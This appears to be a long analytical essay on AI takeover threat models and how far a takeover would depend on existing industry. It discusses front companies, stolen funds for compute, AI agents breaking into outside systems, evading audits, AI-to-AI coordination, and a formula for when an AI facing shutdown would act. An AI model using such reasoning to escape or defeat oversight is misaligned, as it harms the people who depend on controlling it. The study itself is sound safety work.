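Customers use factories they could never afford to build. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). It had also made nearly $901 billion of infrastructure commitments, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh, 2026). Those commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace and exceed what the four big cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Suppliers are accepting these promises because they expect Anthropic to keep growing. An AI that managed such a company's purchasing, or wrote the forecasts behind it, could influence what gets built without owning any of it.

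An AI acting alone would have to start smaller. At $2.50 an hour each, a thousand H100 processors cost about $22 million a year to rent. The $1.5 billion stolen from the Bybit exchange would rent 68,000 of them for a year, or about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. In his 2022 argument that AI could defeat humanity, Holden Karnofsky assumed that running one human-level AI takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵, so 68,000 of them could run up to 680,000 such AIs. That is eight times TSMC's workforce, but these AIs could not do the physical work in a fab.

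No cloud company would rent out that many processors without asking who the customer was. An AI cannot own property or sign a contract in its own right, so it would need a person or a company to do this for it. Front companies are easy to set up, and in 2025 the US Treasury dropped a rule that would have made most American companies report their true owners. But banks still ask who owns a company, and large deliveries of hardware need an address. The AI could hide better by spreading its orders over many small accounts, but that would make it harder to run one large system.

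An AI that relied on buying from existing industry would have no guarantee that it could keep buying. A supplier that became suspicious could stop shipping, and a government could forbid sales, as the American government does with advanced chips for China.

### Authority that owners hand over

Owners delegate work to AI because it saves them money, so the AI doesn't have to pay for the control it gains. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes this as the main route to AI control of infrastructure. It argues that people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically", and that anyone who hesitates will lose out to competitors. It describes two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting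 on it, while the other follows the AI without this review. If the AI reliably trades better than people, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

How well this example carries over to industry depends on what mistakes cost. An owner who cares only about profit will check a decision if

*p* × *D* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of checking, including delay, *p* is the chance that the check prevents a harmful mistake, and *D* is the damage the mistake would do. In rapid trading, *c* is high compared with what one bad trade loses. In a fab it is the other way round. In 2019 a single defective batch of a light-sensitive chemical cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue. Even if a check had only one chance in 10,000 of preventing such a loss, it would be worth $55,000, which pays for several weeks of an engineer's time. Chipmakers therefore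 have good commercial reasons to keep checking for longer than traders do.

But an owner who used the formula could stop checking too soon. The owner would estimate *p* from the AI's record, and an AI that behaved perfectly until it was ready to misbehave would push that estimate toward zero. *D* also includes only the owner's loss, so a company would have no financial reason to pay for checks that mainly protected the rest of the world.

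Software companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI. According to Decrypt in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. People probably supervise those changes less well than the figure suggests, since someone can contribute to a change without understanding all of it. Still, staff remain involved in most changes even at an AI laboratory, which has a strong incentive to automate.

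In physical industry, AI has direct control mainly over narrow tasks. MIRI cites the example of Google, which used DeepMind AI in 2016 to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. That system gave recommendations, but in 2018 Google let a successor run the cooling directly, though operators could take over at any time. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI operate valves at a chemical plant for 35 days. In fabs, software already moves wafers between machines and adjusts process settings, while engineers decide on the recipes.

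General-purpose language models have mostly done advisory work. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California installed one to search its technical documents, and PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, began working with Google in 2025 on AI to process applications from new power plants. So far, these examples are weak evidence for MIRI's conclusion. The program that ran the Japanese valves could not plan, and the model at Diablo Canyon does not operate the reactors. MIRI's argument depends on one highly capable system taking over both the control work and the advisory work. MIRI expects this because it thinks companies will put the best available AI wherever it makes money. That is plausible, but it will probably happen later in power plants than in offices.

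### Governments that want growth

A government can give an AI access to far more industry than any one owner could. It can waive permits, guarantee loans, offer land and tell companies whose orders to fill first. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get ventilators from General Motors. GM made 30,000 in about five months for $489 million, using an electronics plant in Indiana and another company's design. The government used GM's factory and staff without owning the company.

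Legal authority has limits even in an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and the owners got their mills back. An AI that relied on one president's support could lose its factories the same way.

If officials already wanted rapid growth, an AI adviser would only need to persuade them to choose projects that also served its own goals. A robot factory that a government builds to get ahead of a rival looks the same as one that an AI wants for a takeover, so public hearings and budgets that disclosed the factory would not reveal the AI's motive. To find the motive, people would have to examine the AI itself or notice that its advice kept favoring projects that increased its control.

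### Using computers without permission

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI systems can therefore gain access to outside computers without anyone's consent, which makes Karnofsky's scenario of a hidden headquarters on a company's servers less far-fetched than it was in 2022.

Access to a company's computers would not give an AI control of its supply chain, though. An intruder in a chipmaker's purchasing system could order a lithography machine, but ASML would take months to assemble it, and its engineers would expect to meet the customer's staff when they installed it. Software access is much more useful for stopping production than for directing it. In 2018 a virus that arrived with a new machine shut down some of TSMC's fabs for up to three days. Nobody could have used the same virus to make the fabs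 produce chips for a secret customer, because wafers and chemicals have to be delivered and finished chips have to be shipped.

An AI could also easily lose stolen computing time once the computers' owner found out. Stolen time would be most useful as a first step, giving the AI somewhere to run while it earned money or found people to act for it.

### The factories in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of co-option on an industrial scale is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops Agent-5, an AI that secretly works for its own ends. Agent-5 gains authority by being useful. It advises executives, members of Congress and military leaders, trades favors between them and hides evidence that might alarm them. *AI 2027* says that an open coup might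 succeed in late 2027, but that people could still probably "pull the plug", so Agent-5 prefers to work through existing institutions.

In the race ending of "AI 2027", an American AI convinces generals in 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where an AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers take highly paid jobs there, and the AI guides them through every step of construction by phone or augmented-reality glasses. Converted factories make robots, the robots help build better factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a joint successor, which releases biological weapons in 2030, once the robot economy no longer needs people.

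The scenario uses three of the four channels at once. OpenBrain buys goods and labor, officials delegate decisions, and the government removes the legal obstacles. A footnote in *AI 2027* adds that trade with the human economy has a huge effect early on, while the robot economy is small and depends on shipments from outside. Kokotajlo similarly said in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories or partner with their owners, and would at first pay millions of people to work for it.

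Some of the scenario's financial forecasts have turned out to be cautious. It forecast $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing by roughly 50% a quarter, according to Pejic. If it grew that fast all year, Anthropic took in about $36 billion in the first nine months. The scenario also forecast 38 gigawatts of AI power worldwide, within the range of 30 to 58 gigawatts used above to price a copy of the AI supply chain.

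Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, claimed in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined and could buy Ford "tomorrow". Ford's shares were worth roughly $52 billion at the end of 2025 and had fallen 13.7% by December 3, 2026, according to 中财网's *福特本月股价重挫8%后估值仅6.5倍 2027年盈利前景值得期待* (2026), so the company was worth about $45 billion. Anthropic closed its first trading day in November at $97.17 a share, which valued it at $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its shares had passed $110 by December 1, which implies a value of about $2 trillion.

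Ford would therefore cost Anthropic 2.3% of its own value, or 3% with a 30% takeover premium. Anthropic could pay in cash, using about half of the $107 billion it raised when it went public. OpenAI, which most recently sought a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, could also buy Ford with shares. So Alexander was right about the money, and the gap in value has widened since 2025.

Buying Ford "tomorrow" would be difficult. The Ford family holds special shares with 40% of the votes, so if it opposed a sale, a buyer would need over 83% of the remaining votes. Regulators would also have to approve the deal, and the buyer would take on Ford's debt of well over $100 billion, most of it borrowed to finance customers' cars. A contract to make robots in some of Ford's plants would need much less consent, which may be why Kokotajlo also mentioned partnerships.

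Investors have also been more hesitant than Alexander predicted. He thought it obvious that people would invest in a superintelligence if they could. Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever, but it valued the company at $1.5 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion, and Pejic argues that this made a sale by OpenAI harder. Neither company was selling a superintelligence, though. If the big cloud companies' spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach $2.4 trillion in 2028, enough for the scenario's "trillions", but few industries have kept up such growth for long.

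The scenario's least convincing number is its output of a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, above the range that Denain and Rivière found plausible for humanoids even two years later. Precision gears would be a bigger obstacle than factory space. Ford makes about 4.4 million vehicles a year, and by Todd's method of comparing weights, its plants could make around 41 million robots a year, more than three times what the scenario requires. But 12 million humanoids would take 24 times the world's present supply of precision gears. The scenario's robots are not all humanoids, and an AI might design ones that need fewer of these gears, but it would still have to find a way around the shortage in about a year.

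Alexander's historical comparison is Willow Run, the Michigan factory where Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for one. Ford put up an enormous new building with government money rather than converting a car plant, and at the peak more than 40,000 people worked there. The government gained Ford's skill at organizing production, which was worth more than its existing buildings. Alexander says he is skeptical that superintelligence could shorten such a transition from three years to one, though the other forecasters had studied the question more closely.

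Official support is more plausible. Alexander imagines one country growing at 50% a year with full automation and another at 25% with half-hearted automation. If they started at the same size, the first would be 73% larger after three years. A government that feared its rival might accept a good deal of risk to avoid falling that far behind. The story is also designed to work without superhuman persuasion. Agent-5 needs only the abilities of a good corporate lobbyist and a case that many officials already want to believe.

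In the scenario's other ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, this works because the companies' leaders cooperate and accept token payments. Their cooperation would be necessary because the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

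### Losing control without a coup

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems intend from the start to take over. Most behave well until they can act together, and meanwhile companies and governments put them to work throughout the economy. Co-option provides the money and computers for a secure headquarters, and the systems then build or seize what they need for the final stage.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profit, reported crime or customer satisfaction, but these are only rough substitutes for what people want. Companies and governments that pursue them with powerful AI get steadily better figures, while people gradually lose the ability to see what is going wrong or to correct it. Christiano also described a more sudden ending, in which some AI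 systems might seek influence because doing so helped them succeed in training, and behave well as long as that helped them gain it. A war or natural disaster could then make many of them fail at once, when people depended on them too much to recover.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control even if no AI sought power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxes and soldiers. If AI did the work, paid most of the taxes and fought the wars, companies and governments would have less reason to respond to people. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in others. For instance, companies that had stopped employing people could use their money to shape the laws.

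In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, owners automate their own factories, and the factories slowly stop serving human needs while ownership stays the same on paper. AI therefore doesn't have to build industry or capture it. The argument is hard to test because there is no single event to look for. Governments that depend on oil instead of taxes often treat their citizens worse, which supports the argument. But Norway has had both oil wealth and a responsive government for decades, so strong institutions can survive at least some loss of citizens' economic leverage.

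These arguments describe problems that need different remedies. Catching a dishonest AI would stop the plot Karnofsky describes and the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's second story, but it wouldn't help with measurable goals that leave out what people care about, or with a state that no longer needs its citizens.

### What could stop co-option

Auditors are the owners' most familiar defense. They can compare a fab's orders, electricity use and wafers with the chips that leave it. An AI could falsify the records, but it would be hard to hide a large missing shipment from the customer who ordered it. Audits are much worse at detecting an intention to misbehave later. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. About 11 million cars had the software by the time the deception came out in 2015, after researchers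 from West Virginia measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators might need similar outside checks on AI, in conditions it could not distinguish from normal work.

Competition between owners should also help. If an AI diverted some of TSMC's output, NVIDIA and Apple would complain about late deliveries, and a company whose rival had a dishonest AI would gain by exposing it. This protection is weaker if the rivals all use the same AI, because copies of one model might cooperate across company lines. Anthropic's models receive 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, according to Pejic, although that figure leaves out much of what Google sells as part of other products. Models from different developers could have different goals and would each risk betrayal, so they might not cooperate, and each might then be the best available informant on the others. Karnofsky,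 however, assumed that AI systems would coordinate against people, and in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal.

Liability would raise *D*, the damage an owner has to consider when deciding whether to check. A company that had to pay for all the harm its AI did to outsiders would have more people watching the AI. But no company could pay for a takeover, and after one there might be no courts to make it pay. Liability would work best against smaller misdeeds, which could still expose a dangerous AI early.

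The last defense is to cancel the arrangement. MIRI calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, because people would not agree to do it in time. It cites the US government's proposal in 1931 to turn off the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights. MIRI also imagines a hospital that saves 200 lives a week with AI and 100 without it. Anyone who proposed turning the AI off would seem to be condemning 100 patients a week to death.

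In Cotra's notation, *Y* is output with people and AI, and *H* is what people could produce alone. Switching the AI off would lose 1 − *H*/*Y* of output, which is 50% in the hospital example. That share can keep rising even if the AI stops improving, because *H* falls as staff retire or forget how to do the work. If the hospital had dismissed half its doctors, it might save only 60 people a week without AI, a loss of 70%.

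Japan is a counterexample to MIRI's pessimism. Nuclear power supplied nearly 30% of its electricity before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, and by May 2012 it had shut down every reactor, despite higher fuel bills and calls to save power. But it did so only after three reactors had melted down in public view, and a patient AI would try to avoid giving people such a warning.

Who does the canceling also matters. A single company that gave up its AI would be at a disadvantage to competitors that kept theirs, as in MIRI's example of the investment firms. A government could remove that disadvantage at home, but not abroad, by requiring all of its companies to stop at once.

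## Are there takeover routes that need neither a new industrial base nor the old one?

The case for capture rests on the claim that every realistic route to a lasting takeover depends on existing industry, so one realistic exception would refute it. An AI might need only a few chips, solar panels and robots to outlast people, or it might invent a way of making things without fabs or steel mills. It might also not need to last, or it might rule while people kept the economy running.

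Every AI starts out on computers that people built, so every takeover route depends on the existing industrial base in a trivial sense. The conclusion is worth testing only if it means that an AI must gain the use of a large, working part of that base, such as fabs, power plants and their suppliers.

### A few chips, solar panels and robots

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defended the old idea that superhuman AI could appear suddenly and run on very little hardware. A commenter objected that such an AI would still need human industry, because its robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without it.

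Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. Each chip and panel the robots scavenge can run another copy of the AI, and the robots also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes expected graphics processors to last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The AI would need a long time to learn to make chips, but nobody would be left to interrupt it.

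The commenter replied that the grid would collapse within days and power plants would break down within weeks or months. Byrnes pointed out that the solar panel was meant to make the grid unnecessary. The commenter had missed that detail and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly.

The two were describing different AIs, and arithmetic supports both. The world's AI chips in late 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s and needed about 30 gigawatts, or 2 kilowatts per H100. A typical solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so one H100 would need 25 panels, which could fit on the roof of a large house, and some batteries. A one-gigawatt data center would need 12.5 million panels. An AI that needed only a few chips could therefore keep running on scavenged equipment, while one that needed a large data center would shut down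 soon after the grid failed.

How much the AI could do also depends on how many chips it needs to run each copy of itself or control each robot. If 10% of the processors failed every year, about 640,000 of the 15 million would still work after 30 years. If each could run up to ten human-level AIs, as Karnofsky assumes, together they could run up to 6.4 million. But if controlling one robot took 10,000 processors, the same chips could control only 64 robots.

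Robots made from scrap might also be worse than the robots that built them. Suppose the first robot builds *R* working copies before it wears out, and a robot in each later generation builds only a fraction *q* as many as its predecessor did. Generation *n* then contains this many robots:

*R*^*n* × *q*^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

If *R* is 2 and *q* is 0.9, the generations grow to a peak of 14 robots and then shrink, so the project fails. If *R* is 10, they could grow for 22 generations, but they would run out of scrap before then. The decline from one generation to the next might not continue, because the AI would still have the original design and could improve its tools. But nobody has yet shown a robot that can build one working copy of itself from scrap.

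The AI would have to start making chips before the existing ones wore out. In his debate with Cotra, Lee thought that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Byrnes thought an AI could use a much simpler process. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than ASML's machines and are far easier to build, according to Byrnes, but they are too slow for ordinary mass production. An AI with no customers to satisfy could fill square kilometers of warehouses with millions of them. It would still need pure silicon, clean chemicals and enough robots to build and run the machines. Growing from $1 million of equipment to the $100 billion of a small fab cluster takes about 17 doublings. That would take 20 years at Binder's rate, or about 50 if each doubling took three years. The existing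 chips might last for 20 years but not for 50.

This route weakens the premise that a new industrial base costs far more than an AI could gather unnoticed. The AI still needs that base eventually, but it can wait to build one until after the takeover, when nobody is watching. It also still captures existing hardware, though perhaps only millions of dollars' worth at first instead of trillions.

The thought experiment doesn't explain how human opposition ends. Byrnes used everyone's sudden death as a simplification to find out where the two disagreed, and a couple of robots could not cause it. If many people survived, they could smash the solar panels. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that has to defeat people first. It takes over one country through human puppets, then builds robots there until its industry is about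 the size of the world economy. According to the post, hiding this could be difficult, and chip fabs are the main obstacle. Byrnes's robots need far less because they only have to survive after the conflict, while this AI's robots have to survive retaliation during it. This AI also captures a whole country, so it follows the usual route.

### Machines that grow like algae

A new production technology could make the cost of today's fabs irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this possibility in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of their book's online supplement. They start with algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimeter wide that can double in number in less than a day. Like all living cells, algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins by following genetic instructions.

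Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could improve on these designs. Evolution works through small accidental changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself, so it misses designs that need several changes at once. Proteins also hold their folded shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. An engineer could use proteins to make the first tools, then use those tools to build with stronger materials.

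They rely heavily on Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), which analyzed machines that would place individual atoms. By Drexler's calculations, which they consider conservative, tiny factories could double in number every hour and join to form larger structures such as power plants. Cotra similarly imagines AI eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that copy themselves from common elements within hours. She told Lee it was hard to give this path a very low probability.

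The difficult part is making the first working machine that can copy itself. After that, at one doubling an hour, a millionth of a gram of machinery would become a million tons in 60 doublings, or two and a half days. Limited sunlight would slow the later stages. If making a kilogram of machinery took 20 megajoules, about the energy in a kilogram of dry wood, and the machines used a fifth of the sunlight falling on them, the last hourly doubling would need about 70,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Ireland. But even one doubling a week would be about 60 times as fast as Binder's automated factories.

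An AI could avoid existing industry this way only if it is physically possible for tiny self-copying machines to make computers and power supplies too. The AI would also have to design the machines with few experiments and make the first ones in an ordinary laboratory without alerting anyone. Algae show that tiny machines can copy themselves using sunlight, but they don't make computers. Byrnes suggested that brains show brain-like computers could in principle be grown from common materials. Nobody knows how to grow one that could run an existing AI.

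Critics doubt the chemistry. *Grey goo is unlikely* includes the objection that a machine can't just grip an atom and put it where it belongs. It needs a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms to guide the reaction, much like an enzyme. The chemist Richard Smalley used this argument against Drexler in 2003, adding that enzymes work in water and that much of modern technology uses materials that can't be made in water. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins already help to make bone and wood, which are not proteins. That answers only part of the objection, because bone and wood are very different from a computer chip.

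In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) examined how far research on building diamond-like structures atom by atom had progressed, and doubted that an AI could quickly turn it into working machines. titotal later stressed, in a discussion of the post, that it was a critique of one proposed method and not a refutation of AI risk as a whole. Lee thought that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some new technology, but that developing it might take decades.

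Much therefore depends on how many experiments the work needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call the work "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and expect testing to be fairly short. Progress in protein design partly supports their view. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, published in the newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler wrote that deep learning had opened a path to molecular machinery. But designing a protein is a much smaller task than designing a factory that copies itself and makes computers, and an error in any part could stop the whole factory. Drexler also wrote that readers could mostly set the prospect of such machinery aside for now, because other uses of AI would be transformative enough.

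If the technology worked, the AI could start a new industrial base with little more than the use of a laboratory, and the premise about cost would be false. This would be the clearest counterexample to the case for capture, but also the most speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would defeat humanity even without such a technology, and the takeover story in their book does not assume one.

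### A catastrophe that the AI does not survive

An AI that doesn't care about surviving needs no industrial base. Heninger argued for AI Impacts that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, but this assumes that the AI has long-term goals to survive for. An AI without such goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seek power. Heninger still thought the possibility deserved attention, because some people kill others and themselves.

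An AI with long-term goals might also take the risk if waiting looked worse. Let *a* be its chance of surviving alone if it acts now, *b* its chance if it first waits to become self-sufficient, and *u* the chance that people neither stop it nor replace it while it waits. If it cares only about surviving to pursue its goals, it does better to act now when

*a* > *u* × *b*

With *a* at 10% and *b* at 90%, the AI should wait unless *u* is below 11%. An AI that expected its developer to shut it down next month might well put *u* that low. So the AI's dependence on people would protect them least when they were about to act against it.

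In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer explained why he and his colleagues doubted that AI could easily cause extinction. The Sociable reports that, by their account, an AI would need, among other things, to intend extinction, be able to act in the physical world and be able to survive without human maintainers. Surviving without maintainers matters if extinction takes a long time, for example because scattered groups survive the first attack. But a disaster could kill billions of people even if the AI still depended on human maintainers.

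This route doesn't refute the case for capture, which is about takeovers that last. But it makes that case less reassuring, because an AI that could never hold power might still do enormous harm.

### Ruling while people keep working

A takeover is about who has lasting control, a catastrophe is about how much harm people suffer, and extinction means nobody is left. A catastrophe can happen with or without either of the others. The table shows how control and extinction combine.

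| | Some people survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI keeps control** | It can rule through human workers | It needs self-sufficiency, or equipment that lasts until it can rebuild |
| **The AI does not keep control** | People may recover, even after a catastrophe | The AI fails too |

Ruling through human workers needs the least new technology. In the exchange about solar panels, Byrnes asked why an AI could not do what Joseph Stalin did, since Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence. The commenter thought a successful AI takeover would probably happen this way. Stalin waited, made and broke alliances, and used an important post in a party that already governed the country, and he did not have to create an economy from nothing.

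An AI could rule by directing human workers before robots were good enough to replace them. Lee imagined a society in which an AI made all the major decisions and workers with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. Lee thought this would be possible in theory at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but hoped people would not put up with it.

In this arrangement, the AI needs an industrial base, doesn't build its own, and uses the existing one by co-option or force, so all three premises of the case for capture hold. This supports the conclusion that a takeover would depend on existing industry. It also shows that an AI could rule people while still needing their work.

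Being needed could also protect people only temporarily, until the AI had replaced them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would only slow a superintelligence down. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI in lasting control would be in no hurry, so extinction could come at any later time.

But an AI that no longer needed people would not necessarily kill all of them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so they are weak evidence. If Lee is right about robots, an AI would also depend on people for longer. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs while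 people keep doing the rest, because a cheap specialized robot with a human helper will often beat a humanoid that does everything.

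## How long could workers and suppliers still refuse?

Today, the people who run fabs, mines and power plants could stop AI systems from growing by refusing to work. They would lose that power once machines could do every essential job. Ajeya Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Refusal could become much less effective before then, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could look for willing ones.

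### Where a refusal would hurt most

*The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that chipmaking would restrain even a superintelligence for at least 10 to 20 years. A stoppage at ASML, at one of the few companies that can run its most advanced machines, or at a key supplier could delay the rest of the supply chain. But some suppliers with a large share of the market are easier to replace than they look. Ukraine supplied about half the world's neon for chipmaking before 2022, and chipmakers got through the Russian invasion by using stockpiles and other sources.

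Skilled workers may be harder to replace than neon because they have tacit knowledge that manuals don't record. An engineer may know that one machine runs slightly hot and how to adjust for it. The essay's main evidence is that over 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer chips worked in 2025, compared with about half of Samsung's, although both companies use the same ASML machines. Those figures are second-hand, and the share of working chips also depends on their design. TSMC trained its American engineers in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months, so passing on this knowledge takes a long time even when the teachers are willing.

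Samsung's difficulties show how hard it is to copy a fab's know-how from outside. They are weaker evidence about an AI that TSMC installed, because that AI would have the company's data and its engineers' help.

Chip shortages add to the suppliers' power. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the think tank CNAS found that chip production had become a binding limit on AI computing and that new capacity takes years to build. An AI with spare chips could wait out a strike much longer than one that needed every delivery.

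### A refusal that leaked

American export controls are a partial test of whether chipmakers can keep chips away from a determined buyer. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and 4.4% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, there is no public record of more than half.

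*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips reached China. At 2 kilowatts per H100, Epoch AI's median estimate would need 1.3 gigawatts, so the two estimates are similar, though they may cover different periods.

An AI with human accomplices might therefore collect hundreds of thousands of chips through front companies before anyone stopped it. Smuggling a fab would be much harder, because ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year and its own engineers install them. Refusing to sell would probably work much better for chipmaking equipment than for finished chips.

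### How many people would have to say no

A refusal works only if people notice the danger, agree to act and accept the consequences. A quartz miner can't tell which computers the quartz will end up in, and a co-opted company's orders might look normal to everyone who fills them.

The number who must agree depends on how easily the AI can replace them. If it needs *N* workers and *S* people could do the job, it runs short only when the share who refuse is greater than

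1 − *N*/*S*

If TSMC needed 75,000 of its 83,000 employees and nobody else could do their jobs, a strike by 10% of them would be enough to stop it. But if an AI needed 30 million people for work that anyone could do under instruction, more than 99% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would have to refuse. This calculation assumes that the AI can reach and pay everyone, wherever they live, but it shows why expertise matters. An AI that could guide untrained workers through a specialist's job would gain millions of possible strikebreakers.

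Public worry about AI is widespread but falls far short of 99%. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. People lose nothing by telling a pollster this, but workers who strike lose wages and suppliers who refuse an order lose a customer. Governments could compensate them, but only if officials also saw the danger.

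Owners have reasons to make workers less necessary. Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology existed. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could buy it or enter the same business.

### Robot bodies and robot brains

Cotra and Lee debated this timetable in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. Giving their forecasts equal weight would put the chance that workers and suppliers lose the power to refuse within ten years at more than 25%.

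Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. About six years earlier, he saw Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he expected them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon, perhaps because they need maintenance and profit margins are low. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, yet the company is still expanding city by city. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

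Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these aren't very useful mainly because their AI is bad, so better AI could improve the robots that already exist. Lee thought the bodies were inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

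Frequent repairs would hurt a robot business more than they would hurt an AI trying to survive. Suppose a robot works *m* hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes *h* hours of another robot's time. The share of robot labor left for other work is

1 − *h*/*m*

A robot that worked around the clock and broke down once a week would have an *m* of 168. If each repair took eight hours of robot labor, 95% of the robots' labor would still be available for other work. If each took 168 hours, the robots would do nothing but repair one another. Lee accepted that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down weekly. But the robots would have to be good at repairs, and someone would have to make the spare parts.

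### If every chip worker vanished

Lee guesses that restarting the fabs might take decades if every chip worker vanished, because the work depends on tacit knowledge. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from causing defects.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She also said AI might learn well enough to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, though it would do them badly at first.

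Her first reply points to a weakness in the thought experiment. Lee's workers vanish all at once, but real automation would happen while they were still there to demonstrate, explain and correct. Workers who helped train an AI this way would also make any later strike less effective. Her second reply is less convincing for chips because, as the Samsung engineer pointed out, a single experiment in a fab can take months, and faster thinking would not shorten it much.

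They also disagreed about how much fab owners would gain from replacing people. Lee doubted that it would make a fab run dramatically faster, and expected most routine work to be automated already. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that American chipmaking is short of trained workers. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, so the main gain would come from opening more fabs.

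TSMC's incentive to automate its fabs is large if labor limits the number of fabs, and modest if machines and know-how do. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, which is an assumption, the whole workforce costs about $8 billion, or 5% of sales at the pace of early 2026 in TSMC's accounts. Saving part of that would make little difference to the company. A 10% increase in sales at the same gross margin would add about $10 billion a year in gross profit.

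### The work that still needs hands

In the fifth part of his series on automated industry, Damon Binder asked which jobs a self-copying economy would need. He combined the mix of industries from his growth model with a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. The resulting jobs don't include waiters, teachers or lawyers, because an economy that only builds more of itself doesn't need them.

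| Kind of work | Share of labor | What could replace people |
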